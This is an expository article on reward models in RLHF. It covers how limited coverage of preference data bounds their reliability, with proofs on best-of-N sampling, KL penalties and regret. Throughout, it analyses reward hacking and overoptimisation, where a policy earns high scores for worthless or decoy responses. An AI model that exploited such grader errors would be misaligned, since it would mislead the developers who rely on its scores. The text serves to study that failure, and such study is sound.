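# How the coverage of reference data limits the reliability of learned reward models

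## How a reward model is trained, and which outputs its data cover

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores for qualities that no program can check exactly, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful. They ask people, or other models, to compare sample answers, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then use it to score far more answers than people could read. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

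A policy is a language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reference model is the policy whose sampled responses make up the reward model's data, and optimisation usually starts from it. The true reward is the quality that developers want the reward model's score to measure, which nobody observes directly. A grader is anything that scores outputs, such as a reward model, a safety classifier or a language model prompted to act as a judge.

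### From prompts to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company gathered about 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Some came from customers trying out its models on a web page, and hired labelers wrote the rest. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine sampled answers, which produced between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. These data were noisy, with two labelers agreeing on about 73% of comparisons.

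*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, includes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements on the answers of many models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that political positions can change. The user prefers GPT-4's answer.

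To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores GPT-4's answer, which the user chose, at 2.0 and the other answer at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the predicted probability of the user's choice is 82%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which here is about 0.20. If the user had chosen the other answer, "Jacob Zuma", the predicted probability of that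 choice would have been only 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The correction to the two scores would have been about four and a half times as strong and in the opposite direction. Training consists only of repeating these corrections over the whole dataset.

The reward model is normally a language model with its last layer replaced by a small one that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used this method. It added such a layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model, and trained the model with the same formula on human preference pairs. One pass through the data worked better than several.

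The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since labelers only compare answers to the same prompt. A score therefore has no natural zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after its initial pretraining, reports that one reward model gave the preferred answers in one public dataset an average score of about −4 and the rejected answers in another an average of about 12. This does not show that the rejected answers were better.

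The other consequence is that the comparisons cannot determine how some features should affect the score. Liu and colleagues write the score in its simplest form as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, and show that fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Take a feature that records whether an answer cites a court case that does not exist. If none of the labelled answers does so, the feature is zero on both sides of every comparison and its weight drops out of the calculation, so a weight of plus five fits the data exactly as well as a weight of minus five. The same happens if every labelled answer has the feature.

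In a neural network the features overlap, so the model will still score an answer with an invented citation. That score depends on the network's starting weights, the details of training, and whatever the answer has in common with the labelled ones, such as a formal tone. The score may well be right, but the data contain no comparison that tests it.

### Two uses of the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which developers sample N responses from the reference model, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert, four answers to one prompt score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, so best-of-4 returns the third. This does not change the language model. Rejection sampling is similar, but developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, typically after sampling 10 to 30 or more for each prompt.

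Best-of-N selects its output from N samples drawn from the reference model. A response can be selected only if it appears among those samples, so its probability of being the final output is at most N times its probability in a single draw. The density ratio is a response's probability under one policy divided by its probability under the reference model, so for best-of-N it is at most N.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons, and the score keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall, which is known as overoptimisation. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The quantity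 to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average logarithm of the density ratio, and the average runs over the responses that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

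For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reference model gives 90% and 10% of the time, and training moves the policy to 50% each. The density ratios are 0.56 and 5, their natural logarithms are −0.59 and 1.61, and the average of these logarithms under the new policy is 0.51. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty on the answer that became five times more likely is about 0.16 points. If the reward model scores that answer a full point above the other, training will raise its probability above 50%.

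According to Lambert, this penalty is the most popular way to restrain optimisation in RLHF as of 2026. It appeals partly because it seems to keep the policy near the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, though whether it does so depends on who wrote those answers.

### Whose answers, and which anchor

In theoretical work, one model usually fills every role. In the setting of *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026), each training example consists of a prompt, two independent responses from the reference policy and a label marking the response with the higher true reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes a base model that supplies the examples for human feedback and is then fine-tuned.

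The model that supplies the labelled answers need not be the one that anchors the KL penalty. InstructGPT came close to the textbook case, in which one model does both. OpenAI anchored the penalty to a model trained to imitate the labelers' own demonstrations, and most of the labelled answers came from models of that kind, with some from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning.

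Later datasets stray further. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 whose preference data mix answers from the model in training with answers from a larger pool of models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models of 2025, the preferred answers came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. (Developers often use such datasets to train a policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model, but the question of who wrote the answers is the same.)

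*Rufus-Air* used an off-the-shelf reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score fresh answers from a policy built on a different base model, GLM-4.5-Air. The policy improved on the main measure, its win rate against an older GPT-4 with another language model as judge. That rate rose from 83% to 89% on a set of hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. When the policy was trained on prompts from HelpSteer3, a public dataset with more varied and complex instructions, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. *Rufus-Air* also left out instruction-following and agentic prompts, because its developers judged that the reward model could not reliably assess whether an answer met complex constraints. The final training set was 75,815 prompts from an older and simpler collection.

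Missing coverage may not fully explain this case, because complex instructions are harder for anyone to grade and *Rufus-Air* does not separate unfamiliar prompts from difficult ones. The case does establish that a good result with a borrowed grader on some prompts is little guide to its reliability on others.

The split between the roles also limits what the KL penalty can guarantee. A small KL divergence means that the policy still writes much as its anchor does. If the anchor did not write the labelled answers, a small divergence does not by itself show how close the policy is to the reward model's data. The mathematical analysis mostly assumes that one model fills both roles, and its guarantees need that assumption or a substitute.

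### Covered prompts and covered responses

The covered region is the set of prompts and responses that the reward model's data sample often enough to constrain its scores. A prompt is covered if the data collection process draws similar prompts reasonably often. A response to a given prompt is covered if the model that supplied the answers writes similar responses often enough for them to appear in comparisons.

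The InstructGPT data were more than 96% English, so a question in Swahili lay at the edge of what they covered, even if the answer was ordinary. This is an example of prompt shift, a change in what people ask relative to the reward model's training data. A request for a short poem was surely familiar, but a poem of one word repeated four hundred times probably was not. This is an example of response shift, a change in how the model answers. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts causes response shift as the policy changes. Prompt shift comes from new users, new tasks, and how developers gather data. Casper and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the conversations people happen to produce match any particular distribution well.

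*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gave early formal definitions of the two kinds of coverage. Context coverage is the number of prompts with feedback divided by the number of all possible prompts, and output coverage is the number of responses with feedback divided by the number of all possible responses to those prompts. The paper describes both fractions as "extremely small". With so little coverage, many different reward functions fit the labelled data perfectly, and almost all of them are wrong elsewhere. The paper lists the resulting errors among the main causes of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted.

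This measure is historically useful because it makes the problem clear and separates prompts from responses, but it can't distinguish good datasets from bad ones. Chaudhari and colleagues give the LLaMA model's vocabulary as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about $10^{450}$ possible responses of a hundred tokens. Even a superb dataset covers a fraction of these indistinguishable from zero, yet reward models do work on many answers that nobody labelled. Nearly all of the possible responses are gibberish that no policy will ever produce. Later theory instead weights responses by their probability, for instance through the coverage coefficient, which is the average density ratio under the policy of interest.

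Strictly speaking, a language model gives every finite string some probability, including the best answer anyone could write and the most harmful one. At each step, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function exponentiates these numbers and rescales them to sum to one. Exponentials are never zero, so every token has some probability.

Tokens get zero probability only when the sampling procedure cuts off the least probable ones, as Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) explain in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Changing the temperature, which makes sampling more or less random, does not exclude any tokens by itself. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann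 and colleagues (2026) checked how many tokens in human-written text five open models could have produced. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excluded about 8% of the tokens, and top-k sampling with k = 10 excluded about 18%.

These models were fairly small and mostly older, and the figures are for single tokens, so they don't convert directly into a rate for whole passages. Still, if a developer samples the labelled answers with truncation and later samples the trained policy without it, the policy can produce answers that could not have appeared in the data.

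Without truncation, an uncovered answer is one that the reference model can produce, but too rarely for anyone to have sampled and labelled it. The InstructGPT data contain at most nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, or at most 297,000 labelled answers. If the reference model produces some kind of answer once in a thousand tries, about 300 examples would be expected among 297,000 answers. If it produces that kind once in ten million tries, the expected number is 0.03, and the reward model's score for it is pure extrapolation. Coverage has to be defined over groups of answers because any particular paragraph is extremely improbable. The answers in a group must be similar enough that a label on one informs the score of another, and nobody has a precise account of which answers are similar in this sense for a given neural network. The boundary of the covered region is therefore imprecise,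 and it depends on the network as well as the data.

A reward model can also fail on prompts and responses that its data cover well. Suppose that a prompt and four equally good answers are all of a familiar kind, and that the reward model's scores carry small random errors. Best-of-4 will return the answer whose error raises its score the most, so that score will overstate the answer's quality. Reinforcement learning selects errors in the same way, over many more answers, and it can also move the policy towards responses that the data never sampled. When a model trained against a reward model goes wrong, prompt shift, response shift and this selection of errors may all contribute, and a fall in true reward is not enough to identify which of them did.

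More labels of the same kind reduce the random errors in a reward model's scores, but they do little to improve its scores for answers that the reference model almost never produces. Yet developers use reward models to find answers better than the reference model's usual ones, and sometimes to detect much worse ones. Both uses depend on how far outside its training data a reward model's scores can be trusted.

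## Proofs: how error on covered data carries over to other outputs

A reward model's average error on the reference model's responses sets an upper bound on its average error under any other policy. The bound rises as the other policy puts more probability on responses the reference model rarely generates. Most proofs about how reward models perform outside their training data start from this bound.

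### Reweighting the error

Take a single prompt. Let $\hat r(y)$ be the reward model's score for response $y$, $r^*(y)$ the true reward, and $e(y) = |\hat r(y) - r^*(y)|$ the size of the error. A developer wants the average error under a new policy $\pi$ but has labels only for responses from the reference model. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ turns one average into the other:

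$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,e(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w(y)\,e(y)]$$

Here $w(y)$ is the density ratio. This step is exact if the reference model gives some probability to every response the new policy can produce, which is true unless developers truncate the sampling.

The next step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

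$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w\,e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}$$

The last factor is the root of the mean squared error on reference samples, written $\varepsilon^2$. The other factor contains the coverage coefficient, because one of the two density ratios cancels the reference probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2] = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^2} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w] = C^{\pi}$$

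Together these give the central result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|\hat r(y) - r^*(y)|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi}\cdot\varepsilon^2}$$

The coefficient equals 1 when the two policies are identical and is larger otherwise. If it grows a hundredfold, the mean squared error must shrink a hundredfold to keep the same guarantee.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's responses falls in a region where the true reward is 0 but the reward model gives a score of 1. Everywhere else, its scores are correct and below 1. The mean squared error is $1^2 \times 0.0001 = 0.0001$, so the root mean squared error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Now suppose a policy writes only responses from that region, in the same proportions as the reference model does. Each of them is 10,000 times as likely as under the reference model, so the coverage coefficient is 10,000 and the bound is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times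 0.0001} = 1$. The policy's actual average error is also 1, so the inequality cannot be improved without further assumptions.

The error is much smaller for a milder policy that puts 1% of its probability in the bad region and otherwise matches the reference model. Its coverage coefficient is about 1.98, which gives a bound of 0.014, and the actual error is 0.01.

The bound can also be far too high. A reward model that is wrong by 0.01 on every response has the same mean squared error of 0.0001, yet its average error is 0.01 under every policy, including the one confined to the bad region. The mean squared error does not show where the errors lie, so the bound has to hold for the worst possible arrangement.

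In practice, developers do not know $\varepsilon^2$ either. They estimate it from a sample, and 10,000 reference responses have a 37% chance of including none from the bad region, which would make the measured error zero. Even after 10,000 checks without a mistake, developers could not rule out a bad region with a probability of 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level.

The same inequality covers changes in the prompts. The density ratio then compares the probabilities of whole prompt-response pairs, so it is the prompt's ratio multiplied by the response's ratio. If users ask a kind of question 50 times as often as it occurs in the training data, this multiplies the ratio by 50, even if the policy answers exactly as the reference model would. The theorems on choosing among sampled responses fix one prompt and concern only the responses. In all of these results, the denominator is the probability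 under the model on whose responses the error is small, which need not be the one the KL penalty is measured against.

### What no selection method can avoid

Developers care less about the error itself than about the quality of the responses they end up with. The usual yardstick is regret, the average true reward of a good comparison policy $\pi^*$ minus that of the policy $\hat\pi$ that the method produces. With $J$ for average true reward, and provided that $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the reward model's scores,

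$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*] \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} + \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\varepsilon^2}$$

So the loss has two sources. The reward model may underrate the good responses that $\pi^*$ generates, or it may overrate the ones that $\hat\pi$ generates. Optimisation tends to make the overrating worse.

Could a cleverer way of using the scores avoid this loss? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that in the worst case it cannot. Their setting allows a method to draw as many responses as it likes from the reference model and to see each one's score and probability. For any such method, and any coverage level $C$ from 16 up to the largest that the reference model permits, there is a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error at most $\varepsilon^2$, and a comparison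 policy with coverage coefficient at most $C$, such that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\cdot\varepsilon^2}$$

With the example's coefficient of 10,000 and mean squared error of 0.0001, no method can guarantee a loss below 0.25, however much computation it uses.

The proof starts from a reward model that gives every response the same score, then chooses the true reward based on how far the method's policy moves from the reference model. If the policy moves far, the proof assigns low true reward to the responses it moved toward, so the unmodified reference model does better. If the policy stays close, the proof assigns high true reward to responses that the reference model rarely writes, so a policy that writes more of them does better. The scores are the same in both cases, so the method can't use them to distinguish the two. In both cases, the difference between score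 and true reward is largest where the density ratios are largest, because a big error there adds little to the mean squared error.

The square root is the important part of the lower bound, since the factor of one quarter only changes the constant. Huang and colleagues also give a method, based on a chi-squared penalty, whose regret matches the bound up to a constant, so $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ is the correct worst-case rate.

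*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a related bound on regret. It applies when developers optimise a policy with a KL penalty, using a cheap judge that they have recalibrated against true scores on a chosen set of outputs. The bound depends on the recalibration error over those outputs and on a coverage factor, which can be unbounded if the optimised policy often writes outputs that are rare in the chosen set. The paper measures the error by its variance, which ignores any constant offset and so suits scores with no natural zero.

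### How many samples to draw

The density ratio of best-of-N is at most N, so its coverage coefficient is also at most N, and the central inequality limits its average error to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. For best-of-4, this limit is twice the root mean squared error. It includes the error that comes from selecting responses whose reward is overestimated, even when the reference data covers those responses fully.

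A larger N also has a benefit, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. Huang and colleagues combine the two effects. If $R_{\max}$ is the top of the reward scale, then up to constant factors, and once N exceeds roughly the coverage coefficient of $\pi^*$ times a logarithm,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_{N}) \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

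The proof of the falling term compares best-of-N with rejection sampling, which uses the same N draws to approximate a sample from $\pi^*$. Rejection sampling accepts each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of its density under $\pi^*$ to its density under the sampling policy. With enough draws, it almost always accepts one, and its output then closely resembles a response from $\pi^*$. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of those same draws, so it does at least as well by the reward model's scores. It can still fall short of $\pi^*$ because rejection sampling might accept none of the draws and because the scores contain errors.

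The table below uses a coverage coefficient of 10 for $\pi^*$, a mean squared error of 0.0001 and a reward scale from 0 to 1. It leaves out the constants and the logarithm, so only the pattern matters. The last column gives the chance that N draws include at least one response from the 1-in-10,000 bad region.

| N | Falling term | Rising term | Sum | Chance of drawing from the bad region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
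| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.0% |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 63% |

The sum is smallest near N = 159. At N = 10,000, the draws include a response from the bad region 63% of the time. Best-of-N returns that response whenever it appears, because the reward model gives it the highest score.

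At the best choice of N, the regret bound is proportional to the cube root of $C\varepsilon^2$, whereas the lower bound for all methods is proportional to the square root of the same quantity. When the error is small, the cube root is larger, at about 0.1 against 0.03 in the table's case. To halve the regret, a developer would need to cut the mean squared error by a factor of eight instead of four. Huang and colleagues show that this gap is real, because in some cases best-of-N does no better than its bound for any N.

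They also use a prompt with only three possible responses to show that the loss described by the rising term can actually occur. One response is ordinary and has a true reward of zero, one is excellent, and the third is a decoy that the reference model generates with probability $1/(2N)$. The learned reward model scores the decoy highest, but the decoy's true reward is $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ below that of the excellent response. For N = 100 and a mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ of 0.0001, the decoy has a probability of 1 in 200 and a true reward 0.1 below that of the excellent response. The 100 draws include the decoy about 39% of the time, and whenever they do, best-of-100 returns it.

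This construction uses a different decoy for each N, while a real reward model has the same errors whatever N is. For the 1-in-10,000 region, best-of-100 has an average error of about 0.01, a tenth of the rising term. At N = 10,000, the average error is 0.63 and the rising term is 1. A given reward model's error may therefore be far below what the theorem allows at some values of N and close to it at others, and developers usually do not know which values are which.

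A bound with a minimum does not prove that the true reward has a peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied how the true reward itself changes with N. They compare best-of-N to an auction won by the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Their theorem states that, as N grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. If it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general, but it holds if the true reward, plotted against the score, itself turns at most once. If the true reward falls, rises and falls again as the score increases, the average under best-of-N can do the same as N grows, and a developer who stops at the first dip may miss a better N.

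Best-of-N has a better guarantee under a stricter kind of coverage. The uniform coverage coefficient is the largest density ratio that any response has under $\pi^*$, instead of the average:

$$C_\infty^{\pi^*} = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

If N is somewhat larger than this number, the regret is at most about $\sqrt{C_\infty^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$, up to a logarithm, which is the square-root rate again. But the largest density ratio can be enormous while the average stays small. Suppose a policy draws one answer in 100,000 from a group whose density ratio is 100,000, and otherwise matches the reference model. Its coverage coefficient is about 2, but its uniform coefficient is 100,000.

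The two coefficients are equal when answers are either right or wrong and $\pi^*$ draws from the right ones in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem 5% of the time, both are 20. Huang and colleagues think this explains why well-tuned best-of-N performed about as well as their own method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy in those experiments also depended heavily on the reward model. With Mistral-7B as the reference model and 8,192 samples per problem, selection by a small reward model, OASST, lowered accuracy on school arithmetic by 12% relative to single samples, while selection by a larger one, ARMO-RM, raised it by 64%. The density ratio was at most 8,192 in both cases, so the difference must come from the reward models' errors.

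### Counting wins instead of measuring quality

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by changing how error and success are measured. They point out that developers fit reward models to comparisons and often evaluate policies by comparisons too. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N returns.

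Error here means the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, the probability that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two reference responses is better. If only one of them scores the two responses equally, that counts as half a disagreement. Success means the win rate, the probability that a response from the policy beats one from the reference model.

A disagreement about a pair is never larger than 1, so the proof can do without Cauchy-Schwarz. It splits the density ratio at some level $M$. Below that level, reweighting multiplies the pairwise error by at most $M$. Above it, the proof simply adds the policy's excess probability:

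$$\big|\text{true win rate} - \text{win rate by score}\big| \;\le\; M\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{E}_M(\pi) = \sum_y \max\big(\pi(y) - M\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),\, 0\big)$$

For best-of-N, the density ratio never exceeds N, so with $M = N$ the excess is zero and the bound is $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$. In the 1-in-10,000 example, the reward model misranks a pair when exactly one of the two responses is from the bad region, which happens about 2 times in 10,000. The bound for best-of-100 is therefore 0.02, compared with 0.1 from squared error. The scores overstate the win rate by about 0.01.

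The full theorem again has a term that rises with N and one that falls, which is the excess probability of the comparison policy:

$$\text{win-rate regret} \;\lesssim\; N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}) + \mathcal{E}_{N/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}(\pi^*)$$

Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound for every method with the same access to samples and scores. It matches this result up to a logarithmic factor, so best-of-N with the right N is essentially optimal for win rate. The lower bound assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is a reasonable idealisation for long texts.

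| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Error on reference samples | Average squared difference between score and true reward | Share of response pairs that the score ranks wrongly |
| Success | Average true reward | Chance of beating a reference response |
| Distance of the comparison policy | Average density ratio | Probability in excess of M times the reference model's |
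| Cost of raising N | Grows with the square root of N | Grows in proportion to N |
| Best-of-N at its best N | Falls short of the optimum in some cases | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

The two results are compatible because a small squared error does not guarantee a small pairwise error, or the reverse. A reward model that multiplies the true reward by a positive constant ranks every pair correctly but can have an arbitrarily large squared error. Sriraman and Block construct a case in which half of all responses are almost equally good, so tiny random errors scramble their order. The pairwise error then stays at 1/16 or more however small the squared error becomes. When every answer is either right or wrong, average reward and win rate measure the same thing up to a constant factor.

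Average reward and win rate differ more deeply in how they treat rare responses with extreme value. The worst cases for average reward depend on these few responses, but they barely affect win rate, since each comparison counts as one win or one loss whatever the margin. Sriraman and Block prove how far apart the two goals can be. Suppose a reward model gives the same top score to 1% of responses, most of them truly valuable and a few worthless. A method that selects by score can't tell them apart, so it will sometimes return a worthless one. Multiplying the true value of the good ones by a thousand changes no ranking, but it makes the loss in average reward a thousand times larger. With no upper limit on rewards, that loss can be arbitrarily large while the pairwise error is close to zero.

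The choice of analysis therefore depends on the task. A win rate is probably the better measure of a chat assistant's everyday quality, and tuned best-of-N deserves its popularity there. But a win rate is a poor measure if one dangerous answer would do more harm than a thousand slightly dull ones.

According to both analyses, N can be too large. In the running example, best-of-10,000 returns a worthless response 63% of the time, and its win rate is at most about 37%. To fix this, Sriraman and Block suggest drawing N responses and returning one at random from the top-scoring fraction $1/M$. This keeps the density ratio at about $M$ or below, however large N is. With $M = 100$ and 10,000 draws, the rule returns a response from the bad region only about 1% of the time. The developer still has to choose $M$, and a small $M$ rules out policies that depend on rare but excellent responses. If evaluators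 compare the policy's answers with those of another model, such as GPT-4, instead of the reference model's, the guarantee weakens by a factor equal to that other model's largest density ratio.

### Responses that share features

The density ratio treats each response separately, so an analysis based on it cannot use a label on one response to estimate the reward of another. Real reward models generalise across responses, and a different notion of coverage takes this into account. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r^*(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$, so training only has to find the $d$ weights. In a language model, the features might be the outputs of the last hidden layer.

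Each labelled comparison gives information about the features in which its two responses differ. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference in features for the $i$-th of $n$ comparisons, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\delta_i\delta_i^\top$, a matrix that records how often and how strongly each feature varied. If $v$ is the difference in features between two new responses, the error in the predicted difference of their scores satisfies another Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

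$$\big|v\cdot(\hat\theta - \theta^*)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}\;\cdot\;\big\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\big\|_{\Sigma}$$

Zhu and colleagues show that the last factor shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. The other factor measures coverage and depends on the features of the new responses, not on their probabilities.

Suppose the reward model uses two features: whether an answer admits uncertainty and whether it includes a worked example. In half of the comparisons the answers differ only in the first feature, and in the other half they differ only in the second. No labelled answer has both. The coverage factor for comparing an answer that has both features with one that has neither is $\sqrt{2+2} = 2$, compared with about 1.4 when the answers differ in a single feature. The reward model can therefore score the new combination almost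 as reliably as the familiar ones, even though the reference model may never have written such an answer and the answer's density ratio may be very large.

If worked examples had varied in only 1 comparison in 10,000, the coverage factor would be about 100. If they had never varied, the matrix would have no inverse and there would be no finite bound, as with the invented court case. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for developers who choose which items in a fixed pool to label. If the pool lacks a feature direction that the best policy uses, no selection of items to label can recover it.

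At the other extreme, each response has its own feature and shares none with the others. Zhu and colleagues point out that coverage then depends on chains of comparisons. If labelers compared A with B and B with C, the data determine the relative scores of A and C. If a response is outside every chain, the data don't determine its score, however many labels the other responses have.

Picking the response with the highest score can also fail even when the data cover the good responses. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which this rule loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are collected. A rule that first lowers the scores of poorly covered responses has a loss that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. This guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy the rule is compared with, because lowering those scores keeps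 the rule from choosing a response whose high score rests on very little data.

The guarantee relies on the features being known, fixed and sufficient. Admitting uncertainty and giving a worked example might each improve an answer but together make it tediously long. The true reward would then not be a weighted sum of the two, and the guarantee would fail for answers that combine them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that in InstructGPT, training could also change the features. If a property never affected a label, training does little to make the network learn a separate feature for it, and the network may merge that property with something that usually accompanies it.

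There are good reasons to think the worst-case bounds overstate the danger. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative. Their lower bound also uses a reward model whose scores carry no information and a true reward chosen to defeat the method. A trained reward model, by contrast, shares features across responses, and its errors are not chosen to do the most damage.

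However, optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates. As optimisation gets stronger, the errors that matter become less like a random sample and more like the errors in the proofs. Shared features can make this worse, because too high a weight on one feature raises the score of every response that has it, and a policy can learn to produce that feature on every prompt.

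## Proofs: what staying close to the reference model does and does not prevent

The error bound in the previous section grows with the coverage coefficient, which developers rarely control directly. They usually penalise the KL divergence instead, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and the logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence from the reference model even if it produces some very rare kind of response thousands of times as often as the reference model does.

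### The policy that a KL penalty favours

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective, average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. Multiply each response's reference probability by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

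The objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy.

Suppose one in a million of the reference model's responses belongs to a certain class. Responses in this class are all worthless, but the reward model scores them higher than all other responses, which it scores equally. The table shows how often the KL-optimal policy writes responses in this class.

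| Score advantage of the class | Share of the KL-optimal policy's responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10β | 2.2% |
| 12β | 14% |
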